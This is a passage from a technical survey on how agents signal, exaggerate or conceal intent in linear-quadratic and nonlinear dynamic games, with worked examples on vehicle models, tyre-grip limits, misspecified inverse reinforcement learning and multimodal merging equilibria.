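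In the LQ version, player 1's equilibrium policy has the form Kₓx + K_θθ. The learner takes a gradient step that reduces its squared prediction error:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ + αK_θᵀ(u₁,ₜ − Kₓxₜ − K_θθ̂ₜ),

where α is the step size. If player 1 acts as predicted, the estimate does not change.

Player 1 plans over the physical state and the learners' estimates together. Its cost at each step is ρ₁ times its task cost plus ρ₂ times the sum of the learners' squared errors, ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². Tian and colleagues' teaching robot had a similar cost but needed reinforcement learning to plan. Here, the learners' policies and their update rule are linear, so player 1 faces an ordinary LQ problem with a larger state. A Riccati recursion solves it and gives a policy that depends on the physical state, the estimates and the true intent.

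### How quickly the estimates improve

Li and colleagues' first proposition gives conditions under which player 1 can make every learner's error shrink by at least a fixed factor per step. K_θᵀK_θ must be positive definite, and the step size must be small enough that the largest singular value of I − αK_θᵀK_θ is below one. To prove it, they let player 1 follow its ordinary equilibrium policy for the true intent, u₁ = Kₓx + K_θθ*. Putting this into the update rule gives

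θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θ* = (I − αK_θᵀK_θ)(θ̂ₜ − θ*).

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the agent pushed by 0.618(g − x), so K_θ is 0.618. For an onlooker with a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 0.618² = 0.81. After ten steps, 12% of the initial error remains.

An agent with no interest in signalling would follow the same policy, so the proposition shows that the learners can converge quickly, but not that signalling makes them faster. Exaggerating the push can speed up learning. Suppose the agent is at 0, its goal is 1 and the onlooker's estimate is 0. The ordinary push of 0.618 moves the estimate to 0.19. A push of 3.24 would move it to 1, but would also carry the agent far past the goal. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ determine how much overshoot player 1 accepts.

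The condition on K_θ can hold only if the intent has no more components than player 1 has controls. For a driver who controls steering and acceleration, it could hold for an intent with two components but not three. The learners might still infer a third component over several steps as the gains change, but the proposition does not cover that case.

### Doing better than under full information

The second proposition assumes that player 1 cares only about its task, so ρ₂ is zero, and that the learners start with the correct estimate. If player 1 plays its full-information equilibrium actions, the estimates stay correct and its cost is the same as under full information. In the full-information game, the other players' policies are fixed, so no small change to those actions would lower its cost. With learners, a change also shifts their estimates, and so their policies. If this gives player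 1's cost a nonzero gradient at the equilibrium actions, some small change lowers the cost below its full-information value.

A two-round tug of war shows the effect. A marker starts each round at 0. Player 1 wants it at 3 and player 2 wants it at 0. Each player's loss is the squared distance of the marker from its target plus the square of its own pull. With full information, player 1 pulls by 2 and player 2 by −1, so the marker ends at 1 and player 1's loss is 8 per round.

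Suppose player 2 now learns with a step size of 0.5. If player 1 pulls by only 1.89 in the first round, its cost is 8.025, and player 2's estimate of player 1's target drops from 3 to 2.963. Player 2 then expects less opposition and pulls by −0.988 in the second round, which lowers player 1's cost to 7.951. Player 1's total cost over both rounds is 15.975 instead of 16.

Player 2's estimate was right at the start, so this gain comes entirely from making it wrong. Player 2 also benefits in this example, because the weaker first pull lowers its total cost from 4 to 3.78, but the proposition does not guarantee any benefit to the learners.

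### Nonlinear games and Gaussian beliefs

For nonlinear games, Li and colleagues compute approximate equilibrium policies with the solver from Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. They then use the single-agent iterative LQ method to plan player 1's actions over the physical state and the learners' beliefs.

A learner can now hold a Gaussian belief about θ*, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It assumes that player 1's actions scatter around the policy π₁(x; θ) with the identity matrix as their covariance. For a noisily optimal agent, the covariance would depend on the costs. If G is the derivative of π₁ with respect to θ at the current mean, the extended Kalman filter updates the belief by

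μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ΣₜGᵀ(I + GΣₜGᵀ)⁻¹(u₁,ₜ − π₁(xₜ; μₜ)),
Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ − ΣₜGᵀ(I + GΣₜGᵀ)⁻¹GΣₜ.

The mean still moves in response to the prediction error, but how far it moves now also depends on how uncertain the learner is. In the one-dimensional example with an initial variance of 1, the ordinary push removes 28% of the error in the first step, compared with 19% under the gradient rule. As the learner grows more confident, each correction removes a smaller share of the remaining error, and after ten steps 21% of the original error is left, compared with 12% under the gradient rule. After n steps, the share left is 1/(1 + 0.382n).

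The rate in the first proposition therefore does not apply to this filter, even when the policy is linear. The second proposition also assumes the gradient rule. In a nonlinear game, the solver may fail to converge or may return policies that are not an equilibrium.

### Pots, landers and platoons

Li and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | What the learners don't know | How they learn | Weights |
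|---|---|---|---|
| Two robot arms lift a pot | Which handle the other arm wants | Gradient rule | Several ratios of ρ₂ to ρ₁ |
| A pilot and an autopilot land a spacecraft | Where the pilot wants to land | Gradient rule | ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 4 |
| A person and a robot move a table | The angle the person prefers | Gaussian belief | ρ₂ = 0 |
| A driver leads two automated vehicles | The target lane | Gaussian belief | ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 |

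They compared it with a "passive game", in which player 1 follows its ordinary equilibrium policy while the others learn and adapt.

In the pot test, the right arm at first believed that the left arm was aiming for the middle of the pot. Its estimate improved faster than in the passive game, even when ρ₂ was small. With larger values of ρ₂, the left arm exaggerated its movement towards its handle, and the right arm went straight for the other handle. The method computed each action within 0.1 seconds, and Li and colleagues also ran it on real arms.

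The lander test had linear dynamics because Li and colleagues left out rotation. The pilot's target changed from 25 to 50 partway through the descent. The planner had not accounted for this change, but it did not have to recompute its policy, because the policy takes the target as an input. The autopilot's estimate of the target followed the change faster than in the passive game.

The joint state of the three vehicles in the platoon had 12 dimensions, with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed for each vehicle. The automated vehicles' objectives were to follow the driver's lane, point forwards, save effort and avoid collisions, and each had its own belief about the target lane. Li and colleagues measured regret, meaning a player's cost minus its cost under full information. The driver's regret was lower than in the passive game for every target lane tested.

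They take this as support for the second proposition, but that is the stronger claim that the driver's regret can be negative when the vehicles start with the right estimate. An agent could beat the passive game just by correcting a wrong estimate sooner, without doing better than under full information.

In these tests, the algorithm chose the actions of the driver, the pilot and the person moving the table. A real driver would have to find the right amount of exaggeration without help.

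### What the informed agent has to know

Player 1 needs to know each learner's initial estimate and how the learner updates it. The exaggerated push of 3.24 moves the onlooker's estimate from 0 to exactly 1 if the onlooker's step size is 0.5. If the step size is really 1, the estimate jumps to 2 and is as wrong as before. If the step size is 0.5 but the estimate starts at 0.5, it lands at 1.40. In the last two cases, the ordinary push of 0.618 would have brought the estimate closer to 1.

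Exaggeration also depends on the learner being naive. Taken at face value, a push of 3.24 implies a goal of 5.24. The learner's estimate ends at 1 only because it moves less than a fifth of the way to 5.24. A learner who knew that player 1 was signalling would interpret the push differently.

Li and colleagues suggest that player 1 can reduce such errors by replanning at every step from the observed state. This corrects player 1's estimate of where everyone is, but player 1 still cannot observe what the others believe. Li and colleagues leave inferring the learners' beliefs and update rules from their actions to future work. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximation algorithm for learning to deceive an opponent whose learning rule is unknown. It applies to repeated games against opponents who respond only to how often each action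 has occurred, a much simpler setting than traffic.

The players must also expect the same equilibrium. An LQ game with a finite horizon has at most one feedback Nash equilibrium, but a nonlinear game can have several, for example because either of two cars can go first. If the learners expect a different order from the driver, they may misread an ordinary manoeuvre as evidence about the driver's intent. Li and colleagues assume a single equilibrium and, for games with several, refer to *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020), whose method solves the game from many starting points and follows the solution that best predicts what the other players do.

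Finally, only one player has private information. Two drivers at a junction normally don't know each other's intentions. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-aware Cost Estimation In Nonlinear General-sum Dynamic Games*, warn that treating one agent as fully informed can bias the estimates and cause coordination to fail. In their method, each agent estimates the other's costs.

### Helpful actions that slow down learning

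When ρ₂ is zero, player 1 has no reason to correct a belief unless doing so helps with the task. The furniture test shows this effect. The table started at 0.6 radians, and the robot's belief about the person's preferred angle had a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4. When the person wanted 1.1 radians, the method guided the robot's belief towards the true angle. When the person wanted 0.3 radians, the robot's belief improved more slowly than in the passive game. In both cases the table reached the preferred angle faster and the person's task cost was lower.

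Li and colleagues argue that correcting the robot's belief was not worth the effort because the table was already close to 0.3 radians. The robot's initial belief was also much closer to the truth in that case, with an error of 0.2 radians instead of 1.0. Both differences make correction less worthwhile, so the test can't show which mattered more.

A robot trying to learn the person's preference would do worse here than if the person ignored the robot. The robot interprets each action as part of an ordinary equilibrium, but the person chooses it partly for its effect on the robot.

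A player can benefit from concealment even if the other player knows that it is possible. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Milzman and Maity, 2026) analyses two-player LQ games in which one player has a private type, such as a particular advantage in control. In equilibrium, this player first acts the same way whatever its type, then later reveals its type. Nested Riccati equations solve both phases, so only the time of the switch is left to optimise. In a pursuit game, the best time to switch was partway through.

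Partners with the same goal may also do better by withholding information. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies robots whose human partners don't know what the robot can do. In one five-step game, a robot that could reach either of two blocks always heads for the nearer, less valuable one, as a less capable robot would. The person initially thinks there is only a 20% chance that the robot is the capable kind. In simulations, withholding information was optimal more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, because showing one's abilities takes time away from the task. In experiments with 43 people, participants scored higher in short interactions with robots that withheld information, and rated them about as highly as transparent ones.

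## Turning cars and the limits of tyre grip

A car moves in the direction it is pointing, and the same steering angle turns it faster at higher speed. A linear model can describe this only for small changes. The simplest standard description is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways:

ẋ = v cos ψ, ẏ = v sin ψ, ψ̇ = vκ, v̇ = a.

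Here x and y give the position of the midpoint of the rear axle, ψ is the heading, v is the speed, and a dot marks a rate of change. The driver controls the acceleration a and, through the steering wheel, the curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. The curvature is κ = tan δ / L, where δ is the angle of the front wheel and L is the distance between the axles.

### Heading and speed

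If an observer linearises the model around driving straight along the x-axis at speed v₀, the position follows ẋ = v and ẏ = v₀ψ. The table compares this approximation with the bicycle model for a car that drives 20 m at speed v₀ and a constant heading.

| Heading | True position | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | (19.7, 3.5) | (20, 3.5) | 0.3 m |
| 30° | (17.3, 10.0) | (20, 10.5) | 2.7 m |
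| 90° | (0, 20) | (20, 31.4) | 23 m |

A single linear model may be good enough for a lane change, but a car turning at a junction falls in the last row of the table. For moderate angles, the error grows roughly with the square of the difference in heading, so iterative LQ methods linearise again at every point of the trajectory. If the car's heading stays within 5 degrees of the trajectory's, the error over 20 m is at most about 8 cm.

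The product vκ causes a different error. Its linear approximation around straight driving at speed v₀ is v₀κ, so the predicted turning rate does not depend on the car's actual speed. If v₀ is 10 m/s and the driver slows to 5 m/s for a bend of 20 m radius, the car turns by 29 degrees in two seconds, but the linear model predicts 57. For a car standing still, v₀ is zero, so steering has no effect in the linear model, and a plan based on that model could never include pulling away and turning.

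### The grip limit

A car travelling at speed v on a bend of radius R has a lateral acceleration of v²/R, which its tyres have to supply. On a 20 m bend, that acceleration is 5 m/s² at 10 m/s and 11.25 m/s² at 15 m/s. Linearising v²/R around 10 m/s gives 10 m/s² at 15 m/s. A dry road allows roughly 9 m/s², so the car cannot take this bend faster than about 13.4 m/s.

A quadratic cost cannot represent a sharp limit like the tyres' grip limit of 9 m/s². A penalty on the square of the lateral acceleration rises by less than 5% between 8.9 and 9.1 m/s², even though a car that needs 9.1 m/s² to follow the turn will run wide. A weight large enough to keep the driver safely below 9 m/s² would also discourage ordinary turns at 5 m/s².

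Braking uses the same grip as cornering. In the simplest approximation, the friction circle, the two accelerations must satisfy

a² + (v²/R)² ≤ (μg)²,

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a limit of 9 m/s², a driver on the 20 m bend can still brake at 7.5 m/s² when travelling at 10 m/s, but at only 3.1 m/s² when travelling at 13 m/s. On an icy road with μ = 0.3, the limit is 2.9 m/s² and the highest possible speed on the bend is 7.7 m/s.

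### Tests with real cars

A tyre produces sideways force by pointing slightly away from its direction of travel. The kinematic model takes this angle, called the slip angle, to be zero, while more detailed models calculate the force from it. A linear tyre model makes the force proportional to the slip angle with no upper limit, but a real tyre's force levels off as the angle grows. A car model with linear tyres is still nonlinear, because it contains the sine and cosine of the heading.

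Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues compared the kinematic model with a linear-tyre model in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, using data from a Hyundai Azera that averaged 13.8 m/s on a winding test track. They started each model from a measured state and gave it the recorded controls. After 0.8 seconds, the kinematic model was wrong by 0.40 m on average and the linear-tyre model by 0.27 m. When they calculated the motion in steps of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the kinematic model's error fell to 0.33 m and the linear-tyre model's rose to 0.31 m. The kinematic model improved because the longer steps made its predicted turns wider, which partly compensated for the tyre slip it leaves out.

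They also used the kinematic model to steer the car along a wave-shaped path. The car's average distance from the path was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. The path's shape implies peak lateral accelerations of only about 1.6 and 3.6 m/s² at those speeds, well within the grip limit.

In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) propose that the kinematic model is valid when lateral acceleration stays below half the grip limit, or 0.5μg. They derived this rule by comparing the steering angles that the kinematic model and a detailed simulated car need to follow the same bends. With a grip limit of 9 m/s², the rule allows about 9.5 m/s on the 20 m bend. Their planner enforces the rule by reducing the maximum steering angle as speed rises.

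A newer test shows that this rule does not guarantee accurate predictions over several seconds. For *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026), Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues drove a Nissan Leaf in circles of about 23 m radius and compared its path with five-second predictions. The table gives the root-mean-square sideways error of those predictions.

| Lateral acceleration | Kinematic | Linear tyres | Nonlinear tyres |
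|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 m | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| 4 m/s² | 1.21 m | 0.30 m | 0.34 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.94 m | 0.46 m | 0.68 m |

At 4 m/s², which is within Polack and colleagues' rule for a dry road, the kinematic model predicted circles that were too tight and was off by more than a metre. Their planner can tolerate such errors because it replans ten times a second and a separate controller corrects the steering a hundred times a second. An observer who uses the model to predict what a driver would do over the next five seconds has no such corrections.

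The nonlinear tyre model did worse than the linear one at 6 m/s², even though it includes the levelling-off of the tyre force. Aertssen and colleagues measured the tyres on a test machine and assumed the road had the same friction as the machine. They attribute the errors of both tyre models in this test partly to the tyre parameters and partly to flexing in the steering, which the models leave out. A more detailed model requires more measurements, and someone observing another person's car can make few of them. *Learning based Predictive Error Estimation and Compensator Design* (2020) notes that even the car's mass, centre of gravity and tyre pressure are hard to measure precisely. None of the circles reached the grip limit, so the test does not show how the models compare there.

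### Mistaking grip for preference

Suppose a driver likes to travel at 15 m/s and, if grip were unlimited, would choose speeds with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. On the 20 m bend, grip limits the driver to 13.4 m/s. If the driver is noisily optimal within that limit, the chosen speeds have a mean of 12.3 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.95 m/s.

An observer with an LQ model would conclude that the driver prefers 12.3 m/s. The smaller spread would also make the preference look more than four times as strong as it is. The observer would then predict 12.3 m/s both on a 40 m bend, where a dry road allows 19 m/s and the driver would average 14.9 m/s, and on the icy 20 m bend, where the tyres lose their grip at 7.7 m/s.

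Recordings from bends of different radii would show that the driver has no fixed preference for 12.3 m/s. They would not prove that grip is the reason for the driver's choice of speed, because a driver who dislikes being pushed sideways would also go faster on wider bends. To tell these explanations apart, the observer would need recordings from roads with different friction.

Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, describe the same problem for walking, where the method may treat a constraint missing from the model as a preference. They simulated a two-legged walker with known costs for hip torque, knee torque and changes in torque, then inferred the cost weights from a single step. With the correct model, the average error in the weights was below 1%. When the model's legs were 10% too heavy, or it had to walk 10% too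 fast, the method still identified which cost mattered most. Adding three irrelevant candidate costs harmed the inference more. These results suggest that the method may tolerate small errors in a car's mass, but Rebula and colleagues did not test a model that lacked a constraint, so the size of that error remains unknown.

Even without a hard limit, small errors in the dynamics can matter a great deal. In the one-dimensional example, each unit of push moves the point by one unit, and the agent has a gain of K = 0.618 because it weighs distance and effort equally. If an observer believes that each unit of push moves the point by b, the gain implies a weight on distance of

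q = K²/(1 − bK).

The true weight is 1, but the observer infers 1.19 if b is 1.1, 5.2 if b is 1.5, and 34 if b is 1.6. When b is above 1.618, no positive weight explains the behaviour. An observer who records steering angles and uses the kinematic model makes this kind of mistake at speed, because the model overestimates how sharply a given steering angle turns the car.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, but also gives assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. In the example, such a bound would hold as long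 as b stays well below 1.618.

Some studies measure how well the learned cost reproduces good behaviour, rather than how accurately it captures the expert's preferences. In *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025) overstated the effect of the controls by up to 10% in a small linear system with noisy measurements, and found that their method and an earlier one were about equally sensitive to the error. But they compared the gains that resulted from the learned costs, and they accept any cost that reproduces the expert's policy, so a biased estimate of the expert's preferences could pass their test. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) proves a bound on how much performance a learner can lose when its dynamics differ from the expert's, and proposes a version of maximum causal entropy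 inference that is less sensitive to the difference.

An observer can also treat the dynamics as unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) proposes estimating the reward, the true dynamics and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics together. Separating the true dynamics from the agent's beliefs matters on ice, because a driver who hasn't noticed the ice will enter the bend too fast even if they don't like taking risks.

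### Planning near the limit

To account for grip, an observer has to calculate what a driver would do near the limit, where methods that rely on derivatives have trouble. A linear approximation of a tyre made well below the limit implies that more steering always gives more force, while one made where the force has levelled off implies that more steering has almost no effect. Neither describes what happens when the driver moves from one region to the other.

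In *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning*, Altché, Polack and de La Fortelle (2017) give two further reasons. The formula for how much a wheel slips forwards or backwards switches between two expressions, depending on whether the wheel is driving or braking, and has no derivative at the switch. Wheel speeds also change within about a millisecond, a hundred times faster than the motion of the car, so the planner must use very short time steps. They report that most available solvers seem unable to handle the full problem except in extremely simple situations.

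They do the difficult calculation before any planning. They simulate a detailed model of a car for a tenth of a second under 100,000 random combinations of steering, engine torque and braking, and record the resulting accelerations. The possible combinations of forward and sideways acceleration roughly fill an ellipse with one end cut off. The planner then chooses accelerations directly from a simplified version of this region. In preliminary simulations, this method was more accurate than the kinematic model and took no more computing time.

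Sampling-based control avoids derivatives during planning too. One such method, model predictive path integral control, makes many random changes to its current plan and simulates each changed plan with the full model. It then averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of minus its cost divided by a temperature. The same formula gives the choice probabilities of a noisily optimal agent. The simulation can include tyre forces that level off, and the cost can jump when the car leaves the road. The method needs many simulations at every step. Averaging can also fail when there are two good options, since the average of a plan that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may lead straight into it.

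Altché and colleagues found another problem with random controls. On a dry road, the resulting accelerations were spread almost evenly over the possible range, but with μ = 0.3 they bunched in a few places and left wide areas nearly empty. A planner that samples controls at random on ice would therefore consider some manoeuvres repeatedly and others hardly ever. An observer who estimates a likelihood from such samples would have the same problem Wu and colleagues had with near-duplicate trajectories, and might also have to resample more evenly.

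### Coordinates in which a car is linear

Feedback linearisation removes the error from heading without approximating the motion. It describes the car by its position and its velocity along the two axes of the map, and replaces the driver's controls by the accelerations along those axes, z₁ and z₂. The position then follows

ẍ = z₁ and ÿ = z₂,

which is exactly linear for any heading and speed. To convert these accelerations back into controls, one uses

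a = z₁ cos ψ + z₂ sin ψ and ω = (z₂ cos ψ − z₁ sin ψ)/v,

where ω is the turning rate vκ. A car that drives 20 m at a heading of 90 degrees now simply has its velocity along the y-axis, and the 23 m error disappears. The friction circle also becomes simpler, because it limits z₁² + z₂² to the same value at every speed. It is still a hard limit and not a quadratic cost.

The nonlinearity moves into the driver's preferences. If the driver wants to travel at 10 m/s, the cost (v − 10)² becomes

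(√(ẋ² + ẏ²) − 10)².

This cost is zero for the velocities (10, 0) and (0, 10) but 8.6 for (5, 5), halfway between them, so it is not convex. A quadratic approximation around (10, 0) gives (0, 10) a cost of 100 instead of zero. An observer who approximates only once therefore makes the heading error in the cost instead of in the model of the motion.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use this change of coordinates in their solver for traffic games. For cars, they apply it to a bicycle model whose controls are the rate of steering and the rate of change of acceleration. At the intersection, the new version converged more reliably and, when it succeeded, took 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.87 for the original. In two other scenarios, the transformed speed cost made the solver unstable, so they replaced it with a penalty on the distance from a point moving along the lane at the desired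 speed. With this cost, the new version again converged more often. It took 0.28 seconds instead of 0.42 for four cars at a roundabout, but 0.51 instead of 0.44 for an overtaking manoeuvre.

The replacement cost leads to similar driving when used for planning, but it is a different hypothesis about the driver when used for inference. A driver who wants to travel at 10 m/s and has been held up for two seconds is 20 m behind the moving point. The original cost is zero as soon as the driver is back at 10 m/s, whereas the replacement stays at 400 until the driver speeds up to make up the lost distance.

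The conversion also fails at zero speed, where the formula for ω divides by zero, and it becomes unrealistic at low speeds. A sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² requires a turning radius of 20 m at 10 m/s, but only 20 cm at 1 m/s. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues add costs that keep the cars away from such states. Avoiding them seriously limits the method's use for observing city traffic, because drivers who stop to give way reveal much of their intent while stationary or nearly so. The method is also exact only for the bicycle model, so the errors that Aertssen and colleagues measured remain if the tyres slip.

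## Two cars merging with two possible orders

When two cars reach a merge at about the same time, either may go first, and both orders can be equilibria. An LQ approximation around one order leaves out the other. To infer what the drivers want, an observer needs to model them as noisily optimal agents who react to each other, and to consider both orders possible until the cars' movements show which one is occurring.

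### Noisily optimal agents in a game

In a game, an agent's expected cost depends on what the others do, and they act with some randomness too. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, define an entropic cost equilibrium as a set of policies in which every agent i satisfies

πᵢ(uᵢ | x) = exp(−Cᵢ(x, uᵢ)) / ∫ exp(−Cᵢ(x, v)) dv.

Here Cᵢ(x, uᵢ) is agent i's expected total cost of taking action uᵢ now, averaged over the other agents' current actions and all agents' future actions. The agents choose independently at each moment, but each agent's costs depend on the others' policies, so we have to solve for all the policies together. With a single agent, the formula reduces to the one for a noisily optimal agent.

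Mehr and colleagues also describe this equilibrium as a feedback Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which each agent earns a bonus for the randomness of its policy. Because Cᵢ includes future costs but not future bonuses, the two descriptions are exactly equivalent only if an agent's current action cannot change how random its later actions will be. LQ games with Gaussian noise meet this condition because the spread of the actions is the same in every state.

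For those games, Mehr and colleagues prove that each policy is Gaussian. Its mean is the agent's action in the solution to the ordinary LQ game, and its covariance is (2Rᵢ + 2BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹, the single-agent formula with agent i's own matrices. In the earlier example of two agents who push the same point towards zero, each has a gain of 0.355 and Pᵢ is 1.23, so the variance of each push is 0.22. The variance was 0.19 for an agent pushing alone. It is higher with two agents because each helps correct the other's mistakes, so a mistake does slightly less harm.

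For nonlinear games, Mehr and colleagues use the iterative LQ method for games and add the covariance at the end. The result is again a Gaussian around one trajectory.

### Learning costs from drivers who react to each other

One could instead apply a single-agent method to each driver separately and treat the other cars as obstacles that move along fixed paths. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, measured the bias this causes. They simulated two agents that had known quadratic rewards and reacted to each other, then applied Levine and Koltun's method to each. Every inferred weight was 22% to 39% too low, and the ratios between the weights were also wrong.

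Muench and colleagues' own method extends Levine and Koltun's to two agents with separate rewards. It makes the LQ approximation around the recorded movements and works backwards in time, solving for both agents' Gaussian policies at each step. It recovered the true weights in the same kind of simulation, but they did not try it on recorded traffic. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) had already presented a method for any number of players, also with simulated examples only.

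Mehr and colleagues infer costs by comparing simulated behaviour with recorded behaviour. Each agent's cost is again a weighted sum of known features. Starting from a guess at the weights, the algorithm computes the equilibrium, samples trajectories from it and averages their features. It then changes agent i's weights by

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(f̄ᵢ − f̂ᵢ),

where f̄ᵢ is the average feature vector in the recordings, f̂ᵢ the average in the simulations and η a step size. If the recorded drivers came closer to other cars than the simulated ones did, the penalty on closeness falls. The algorithm then recomputes the equilibrium before it turns to the next agent, since a change in one driver's cost alters everyone's behaviour.

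For a single agent, this update follows the gradient of the likelihood. With several agents, it does so only if the other agents' policies stay fixed. They do not, so the procedure is not guaranteed to find the most probable weights. In the tests, it converged to the same weights from different starting points and with the agents in different orders.

In the simulated tests, two or three agents headed for goals while avoiding each other. On most features, the costs learned by Mehr and colleagues' method produced behaviour much closer to the true behaviour than Levine and Koltun's single-agent method did when it treated the other agents as obstacles. But Mehr and colleagues had generated the 200 demonstrations from their own equilibrium model, which favours their method. They also ran the single-agent method with a general-purpose solver instead of Levine and Koltun's fast algorithm, so they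 had to cut the demonstrations into shorter pieces.

The new method was also slow. In the journal version, Mehr, Wang and colleagues report that inference took about 2 hours for two agents and 26 hours for three.

### Results on recorded merges

For real traffic, Mehr and colleagues used 87 merges from the INTERACTION dataset, all at one highway on-ramp in China. Each recording includes the merging car, the car ahead of it and the car behind it. They treated the car ahead as an obstacle, assumed that the other two were in equilibrium, and learned nine feature weights for each.

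Over five seconds, the game model predicted positions clearly better than the single-agent method. It was about as accurate as the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following that Mehr and colleagues had fitted to the same recordings. The table compares averages from simulated and recorded drives.

| Average | Recorded | Game model | Intelligent Driver Model | Single-agent method |
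|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of merging car | 3.27 m/s | 3.37 m/s | 2.88 m/s | 2.95 m/s |
| Speed of car behind | 2.89 m/s | 2.59 m/s | 2.57 m/s | 2.41 m/s |
| Distance from merging car to car ahead | 7.77 m | 7.44 m | 7.95 m | 8.04 m |
| Distance from merging car to car behind | 7.45 m | 8.72 m | 6.84 m | 7.01 m |

The game model estimated both speeds most accurately but both distances least accurately. Its largest error, 1.27 metres, was in the gap between the two cars that it modelled as interacting. Mehr and colleagues consider the three methods similar on distance and say that distances are more uncertain than speeds.

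The recordings also don't test whether the model can determine which car will go first, which is the hardest part of a merge. The "car behind" is by definition the one that ended up behind the merging car, so the order is the same in all 87 cases.

### A game with two good answers

So, Drews and colleagues (2022), in *MPOGames*, show what goes wrong when there are two possible outcomes, using a game small enough to solve exactly. Two players start at 0 on a line and each moves once, by u₁ and u₂. Player 2 wants to end near +1 or −1, with a slight preference for +1, and player 1 wants to end where player 2 does. Their costs are

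J₁ = ½u₁² + (3/2)(u₁ − u₂)²,

J₂ = ½u₂² − ln[exp(−(3/2)(u₂ − 1)²) + exp(−(3/2)(u₂ + 1)² − ε)].

The logarithm acts as a smooth minimum, so player 2 is penalized roughly for the distance to whichever target has the smaller penalty. The constant ε is the extra penalty for choosing the left target.

Player 2 is noisily optimal, with a policy proportional to exp(−J₂). Completing the square turns this into a sum of two Gaussians:

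exp(−2(u₂ − 0.75)²) + exp(−ε) exp(−2(u₂ + 0.75)²).

Each component of the policy has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the policy has two clear peaks. When ε = 0.1, player 2's action u₂ comes from the right-hand component with probability 0.525. The mean of u₂ is 0.75 tanh(ε/2).

Player 1's expected cost is 2u₁² − 3u₁E[u₂] plus a constant, so its policy is a single Gaussian whose mean is three quarters of the average of u₂, or

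0.5625 tanh(ε/2).

For ε = 0.1 this is about 0.03. The paper prints 0.25 tanh(ε/2), which would be about 0.01, but its cost functions give a coefficient of 0.5625 instead of 0.25. The error does not affect the argument, because player 1 stays almost exactly in the middle with either coefficient.

An LQ solution commits player 1 to one side because it expands J₂ around only one of its two low points, which are at about +0.73 and −0.73. Player 1 then moves by +0.55 or −0.55 on average. Ignoring player 1's own scatter, the average cost of moving to 0.55 is 0.59 if player 2 goes right and 3.06 if player 2 goes left. The average cost of staying near the middle, at 0.03, is 1.16 and 1.28 respectively. Weighted by the probability of each side, the average cost is 1.76 for committing to the right and 1.22 for staying in the middle.

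The error shrinks if player 2 has a strong preference. At ε = 3, the exact mean for player 1 is 0.51 and the LQ solution gives 0.56.

The same mistake would distort an inference about player 1. Suppose an observer does not know how much player 1 cares about following, and replaces the 3 in J₁ with an unknown weight k. In the LQ solution on the right, player 1's average move is 0.73k/(1 + k). An observer who sees an average of 0.03 would infer a weight of about 0.04, about 75 times too small, and conclude that player 1 is indifferent to player 2. The observer could detect the error from the scatter, because with so small a weight player 1's moves would have a standard deviation of nearly 1 instead of 0.5.

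In the merging example, the two peaks are in the other player's behaviour, and they matter because player 1 has to average over them. Player 1 has only one good response. The two-peak error in Levine and Koltun's method instead involved options that the agent itself passed over.

Sampling from an LQ policy doesn't restore the second peak. Mehr and colleagues reported that their random policies produced different kinds of interaction in collision avoidance, but *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) found that paths sampled from such a policy all stayed in a tube around one mean trajectory.

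### Keeping a probability for each solution

In an exact treatment, every driver would average over all the ways the others might behave. With N drivers and A modes each, this means A^N combinations at every time step. Stachowicz and Theodorou avoid most of this computation by treating the driver they are planning for differently from the others. They assume that the other drivers have already settled on one equilibrium and wrongly believe that this driver knows which one. The others then play their part in one LQ solution, and the planner only has to find out which.

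Their algorithm, MMELQGames, and its successor MPOGames repeat these steps while the car drives:

1. Solve the game from several starting guesses in parallel and keep the distinct solutions. Each mode z comes with Gaussian policies for the other drivers and a quadratic cost-to-go for everyone.
2. Give each mode a starting probability. MPOGames makes it proportional to the exponential of minus the sum of all the drivers' costs-to-go, so that outcomes that are cheap for everyone are more likely.
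3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the density that each mode's policies assign to the others' observed actions.
4. Choose the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the modes.

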